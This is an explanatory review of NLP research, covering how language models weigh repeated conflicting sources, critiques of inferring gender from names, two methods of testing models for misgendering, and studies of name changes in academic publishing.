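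Repetition also matters outside pronouns. Many chatbots look up documents before answering, and these documents can disagree. Schuster and colleagues tested how 13 models choose between two conflicting claims, each with a source. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and things, so that the models couldn't rely on facts from training. The tables in each pair differ in one detail, such as a date of birth.

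The team first showed each model the tables without sources (context C), then with sources (context C′). They defined the source preference as

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

where P(A) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer in table A. Suppose a model gives table A's date of birth a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 0.70 once table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social media user, SP is 0.15, a preference of 15 points for the registry. The team presented every pair in both orders, because many models favor whichever table is in a certain position, and averaged the results.

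Overall, the models ranked government sources above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government sources and newspapers above both kinds of individual.

Repetition could overturn this ranking. The team set one government table against social media sources in three ways:

- When two different users each had their own copy of the same table, all models switched to the users' answer. The average shift was 33.9 points.
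- When one table listed both users as its sources, the models stayed with the government. The average shift was only 6.2 points.
- When the same user's table appeared twice, all models switched again, with an average shift of 30.0 points.

The last two results are the most informative. A second copy of the table from the same user had a large effect, while a second user had little effect when the table appeared only once. A model weighing the evidence should have done the reverse, because a second copy adds no evidence and a second user does, at least if the two users are independent.

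Asking models about their preferences is not a reliable substitute for this kind of test. When the team asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers significantly reversed the models' actual behavior in 38 of 195 comparisons. Schuster and colleagues also deny that models have preferences of their own, and think they pick up human judgments of credibility from the training data.

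Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The team therefore fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. A frozen copy of the model served as the teacher and saw each conflict without repetition. The student, a trainable copy, saw it both with and without repetition and learned to match the teacher's answer in both cases. The training minimized

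L = 0.2 · D(teacher, plain ‖ student, plain) + 0.8 · D(teacher, plain ‖ student, repeated)

where D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The larger weight is on the repeated version, which is where the student has to change.

The team trained the model with newspapers and named people as sources and tested it with government and social media sources, using a prompt that also told it to consider credibility. When a government table competed with a table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, while the model kept 72.5% of its preference for the government, which went from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the competing source was a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

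In this artificial setting, a program could delete the duplicate table. Real documents often repeat a claim in different words, which makes duplicates harder to find, and the team doesn't know whether its remedy would work on them. The models also had to pick an answer without writing any reasoning steps, so it is unclear whether a reasoning model would identify the second table as a copy.

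## How fairness concepts are defined and measured

Gautam's complaint about the word "reasoning" reflects a broader view that researchers should define an abstract concept before they measure it, and then check that the measure fits the definition. In *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (2025), Gautam observes that NLP researchers regularly use terms such as "bias", "stereotypes" and "interpretability" without defining them. Researchers in each subfield share an understanding of its terms, and they build datasets and make claims about systems based on that understanding.

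### Definitions and validity

Suppose a researcher estimates what share of a conference's authors are women by counting the authors whose first names are usually female. The count has construct validity if it measures the concept the researcher says it measures, here the authors' gender. It has convergent validity if it matches other measures of the same concept, such as a survey in which the authors state their gender. The other measure has to be trustworthy, because two bad measures can agree.

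Some evidence suggests that missing definitions are common. Hobbs (2025) surveyed 55 articles that measure bias about sexuality in NLP and found that most didn't clearly define sexuality. *Position* (2025), which treats the evaluation of generative AI as a social science measurement problem, also separates defining a concept from building the measure. But it allows researchers to revise the definition while building the measure, since cost and feasibility often force them to. This is compatible with Gautam's view, since Gautam mainly objects to concepts that nobody has defined.

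Gautam created a seminar on the subject for master's and advanced bachelor's students in computational linguistics and computer science. It probably took place in 2025, because Gautam describes DeepSeek's R1 paper, released that January, as a late addition to the readings. Every week or two, the students read a paper that analyzes or criticizes a different concept, then used that paper to judge three recent NLP papers. They could also write a report that redesigned a study to address the criticism.

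The reading list includes three of Gautam's own papers as material to criticize: RUFF under "reasoning", WinoPron under "gender", and the Gender Gap Tracker under "names". The tracker is a 2021 system for measuring gender bias in the media, which Gautam helped build with Taboada's group.

### Names as a stand-in for identity

Gautam had already criticized the Gender Gap Tracker in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a paper with Subramonian and colleagues against using names to work out people's gender or ethnicity. Gautam and colleagues note that the tracker tried to allow for non-binary people but still relied on outside tools with only two genders. Its team corrected the mistakes by hand, typically for famous people.

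The paper's basic objection is that a name's associations depend on place and time. Andrea and Nicola tend to be boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Many Chinese names lose their gender association when written in the Latin alphabet. People also change their names, and some choose one that doesn't indicate a gender.

Researchers who use software to infer gender from names need a rule for names that don't clearly indicate gender, and both common rules distort the results. Suppose a tool rates the name Miaoran as 60% female. If researchers label everyone named Miaoran as a woman, they will be wrong about 40% of them even if the tool's estimate is right, and these errors will all inflate the count of women. If they leave out such names, they change the makeup of the group they are studying, because these names are more common in some populations than in others.

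These errors affect some groups more than others. Gautam and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lockhart and others, who compared several tools' predictions with what nearly 20,000 people reported about themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86% depending on the tool, and the rates for some groups reached 100%. Race and ethnicity tools mislabeled 55% to 75% of people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but under 10% of those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean.

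Lockhart's respondents were mostly social scientists in the United States, so even these rates don't apply to other groups, such as the users of an Indian website. Gautam and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know how wrong a name-based analysis is in a new setting unless they ask the people concerned.

The paper also distinguishes between who someone is and how others see them. A name may be a poor guide to a person's gender but a good guide to what a stranger would assume. This leads to different verdicts for different uses of names:

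| Use of names | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Studying what a model associates with a name, such as Marius with "he" | Acceptable |
| Studying how people perceive names in a particular context | Can be acceptable |
| Using invented people whose names stand for a gender | Marginally acceptable |
| Inferring the identity of real people | Unacceptable |

Studies that use names to indicate the gender of invented people are only marginally acceptable, because they harm no individual but reinforce the idea that names reveal gender. Gautam's own study of job recommendations is open to a similar objection because it used pronouns to represent gender.

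The harms to real people include misgendering, erasing non-binary people from the data, and endangering persecuted ethnic or religious groups if someone uses the labels to target them. Gautam and colleagues recommend choosing methods that let people speak for themselves, such as interviews, and documenting the cultural setting of any data on names. They also remind researchers that they can decide not to do a study.

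### The case for inferring identity

The best argument for inferring demographic traits from names is that sometimes nobody has recorded those traits. For example, an outside auditor may suspect a lender of discrimination when the lender has never asked its customers about their ethnicity. Individual customers can't see the pattern, and the lender has no reason to look for it. If the auditor refuses to infer ethnicity from names, the discrimination may go uncounted.

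An auditor can also estimate how many women and men are in a group without labeling each person correctly. They can count each person named Miaoran as 0.6 of a woman and 0.4 of a man, and the totals will be about right if the tool's percentages fit the population.

Researchers still infer gender when they have no record of it. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) studied papers from three NLP conferences and 14 journals in library and information science, none of which publish their authors' gender. The study combined lists of names, two automatic tools and manual searches. It assigned a gender to every NLP author, but dropped 2,057 journal papers (about 9%) for which it couldn't do so, often because they gave only initials. According to the study, names are a weaker guide to gender in Asia than in Europe and America.

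Gautam and colleagues offer an approach that works well for some audits. Much discrimination is a reaction to the name itself, so an auditor could send a lender applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This measures how the lender treats names that people perceive as belonging to a group, without requiring any claim about anyone's identity.

For audits of real customers, their best reply is that if a tool misses most Black customers, it may also miss the discrimination against them. The paper notes that name-based studies of racial disparities in academia have systematically undercounted the contributions of Black researchers. Fractional counting doesn't solve this, because the auditor can't tell whether the percentages fit the lender's customers.

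But the auditor could ask a random sample of customers and use their answers to correct the estimate. The paper's argument about validity seems to leave room for this, since it dismisses only results that come without an analysis of self-reported data. Its recommendations go further and rule out inferring anyone's identity from a name, even in the name of fairness. The ethical argument therefore has to justify the rest of the ban, and it is weaker when the auditor publishes only group totals and labels nobody. The paper doesn't weigh the cost of having no audit at all. (A tool with two genders would still leave out non-binary people, however well the auditor corrected it.)

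### Two ways to test for misgendering

Checking convergent validity means comparing two measures of the same thing. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of test for misgendering. In a probability-based test, researchers check which pronoun a model assigns the highest probability in a gap. In a generation-based test, they let the model write freely and look at the pronouns it uses. Many researchers had used probability-based tests to draw conclusions about what models would write.

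The team used three datasets. RUFF and MISGENDERED were built for probability-based evaluation, and TANGO for generation-based evaluation. To compare the two methods fairly, the team converted each dataset to the other format.

One MISGENDERED item says that Reise's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs and that Reise was very stoic. The next sentence is "___ rarely showed any emotion." To turn such items into writing tasks, the team either cut the text off just before the gap or kept the whole sentence with the correct pronoun filled in, and then let the model continue. The second version tests whether a model can keep using a pronoun after seeing it once more.

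The team converted TANGO in the opposite direction. One item introduces Jaime, an actor who uses "they", and a Llama model continued it with a sentence about a role that "she" played in 2017. The team replaced "she" with a gap and checked which pronoun the model assigned the highest probability there.

They ran both formats on six open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families. The program scored the free text using only the first pronoun. The two methods gave different results on 20.2% of instances overall, and on 24.2% when the person's pronoun was xe.

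This may sound like fairly good agreement, but two unrelated tests can agree often if most answers are correct. The team therefore also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of items that both tests mark as correct, d is the number both mark as misgendering, and b and c count the two kinds of disagreement. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no association. If each test marked 900 of 1,000 items as correct and their results were unrelated, a would on average be 810, b and c 90 each, and d 10. The tests would disagree on only 18% of items, but the MCC would be 0.

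For MISGENDERED, the MCC ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 across models and pronouns, so a model's result on one test barely predicted its result on the other for the same item. Results for RUFF were similar. For TANGO, the range was 0.40 to 0.76. One likely reason for the higher TANGO values is that the models had written the sentences containing the gaps in the converted items, whereas researchers wrote those in the other two datasets, and the models would rarely produce such sentences.

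Two authors then checked 2,400 of the generated texts by hand, 25 for each combination of six models, two datasets (MISGENDERED and RUFF), four pronoun sets and two ways of cutting the text. On a shared sample of 200, they agreed on 96% of the pronoun labels. The automatic scores were often less reliable. The program missed wrong pronouns that came later in the text, and it couldn't detect when a pronoun referred to someone else.

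The hand check also found behavior that counting pronouns misses. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating the name or occupation. Llama-70B did this particularly often for xe, although it used the other pronouns correctly. Some models added gendered words, for example when they were given he/him/his as Elizabeth's pronouns but wrote that "Elizabeth is a girl". Subramonian and colleagues caution that whether such a word misgenders a real person depends on the person and the context.

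They recommend choosing a test that matches how people will use the model, such as a probability-based test for a program that ranks possible sentences or a generation-based test for one that writes text. They also recommend examining more than pronouns and involving the people whom misgendering affects most in designing the tests.

The disagreement alone doesn't show which test is better, since neither had established construct validity beforehand. But it does mean that the 2024 RUFF scores, most of which came from probabilities, are evidence about which pronouns models favor in a fixed sentence and only a weak guide to how often a chatbot would misgender someone.

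### Studies of the field's own terms and methods

Gautam has also worked on studies that examine other researchers' papers in this way. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues collected papers from NLP and related venues that contain words beginning with "democra" for *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024). They found that "democratization" usually means making a technology easier to get or use, and that papers using it in this sense rarely engage with theories of democracy. Papers that use related words, such as "democratic", tend to draw on theories of deliberation and debate.

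The team asks researchers to support the term with suitable theory. This could make individual papers clearer, but it wouldn't give the term a single meaning. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) report continuing disagreement about what democratizing AI means and whether it is desirable. They defend the goal against eight common objections.

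Mosbach and colleagues had to measure another vague concept, influence, in their study of research on models' inner workings. Papers from this subfield were central to a citation graph of ACL and EMNLP conference papers from 2018 to 2023, plus their references and citations. This was evidence against critics' claim that the research offers few insights that others can act on. But a citation doesn't show that the citing paper relied on the finding, so the team also needed Gautam's hand annotation.

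Gautam and 18 co-authors surveyed research on language technology and LGBTQIA+ people in *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 86 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. About 77% dealt with English, and 25 were about pronouns. Most gave the effect on queer people as a reason for the research, but very few involved queer people in developing or evaluating the methods. Of 15 papers on classifying text, mainly to detect hate speech and toxic language, only three did so.

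In the survey, Weber and colleagues also question whether more accurate categories are always the solution. Some people don't want a system to classify them, and the survey argues that current systems give them little opportunity to refuse. It cites theorists who consider data science incompatible with queerness, and others who want to rebuild it with data that communities gather themselves, but doesn't settle the dispute. Gautam's pronoun tests avoid part of the problem because they use the pronoun given in the text, which doesn't require guessing anyone's gender.

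### Name changes in academic publishing

*Making a Name for Myself* (Pranav, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) is a study of what happens when researchers change their names or have names that don't fit publishers' forms. Gautam contributed to the investigation, mentoring and editing, and was one of two authors who analyzed the interviews.

The team surveyed 36 researchers and interviewed 11. Half of those surveyed didn't know whether publishers in their field had a policy on name changes. Of the 22 who had tracked their citations, 18 still found their old names in recent papers. Interviewees reported that the ACL Anthology took about two weeks to update a name, while the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, took six to nine months. The team treats these answers as illustrations because the sample is too small for general statistics.

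For larger-scale evidence, the team extracted the references from 106,410 papers at AI conferences and compared the authors' names with databases that let authors update their own records. Conferences with visible and accessible name change policies had 899 errors per 1,000 papers, and the others had 996. The difference was statistically significant across all papers (p < 0.001) but not quite significant when the team compared conferences (p = 0.057), with only four conferences in each group.

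The total error count only loosely measures the effect of a name change policy. Most errors involved typos, nicknames, or names with several parts, and typos were more than twice as common at ACL, which has a policy, as at ICML, which doesn't. The comparison also starts in 2019, before the ACL Anthology adopted its policy. The 10% gap could easily come from other differences between the conferences.

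Deadnaming, or referring to a transgender person by a former name, is closer to what the policies address. The rate fell 92%, from 25.3 per 1,000 papers in 2019 to 1.9 in 2024, then rose slightly to 2.5 in 2025. Pranav and colleagues credit advocacy and policies from around 2021. But the rate had already dropped to 14.7 in 2020, so the policies can't explain all of the decline.

This trend is based on few cases. Annotators classified 2,738 mismatched names and marked about 41 of them (1.5%) as deadnames. To protect people's privacy, they saw only the two versions of each name and didn't look anyone up, so they seem to have judged from names alone whether someone had transitioned. That is close to the kind of inference that Gautam's 2024 paper rejects. The good agreement between annotators doesn't establish that they were right.

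Interviewees described serious distress and fears for people's safety, which are reasons for better policies regardless of these statistics. The team recommends that publishers change names on request without requiring legal documents, and check references automatically before publication. It has released a free program for such checks.

### Surveillance and the ethics of language technology

In the ethics statement of the teaching paper, Gautam describes language technologies as products of society that carry values and are not objective. They want students to encounter this view because some will later have power as system designers. Gautam also asked students not to use language models for assignments, so that they would learn to form their own ideas.

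In their March 2026 paper on reasoning training, Gautam warned that tracking references to people can aid surveillance. The warning applies to Gautam's own research, because a system that links every "she" in a set of documents to the right woman is less likely to misgender her but also makes it easier to compile a file on her.

The names paper raises the same concern about programs that guess ethnicity or religion. Gautam and colleagues write that using NLP for surveillance and targeting can threaten the safety of entire groups. They add that the European Union's AI Act tries to reduce this danger, but doesn't apply when authoritarian governments use such technology.
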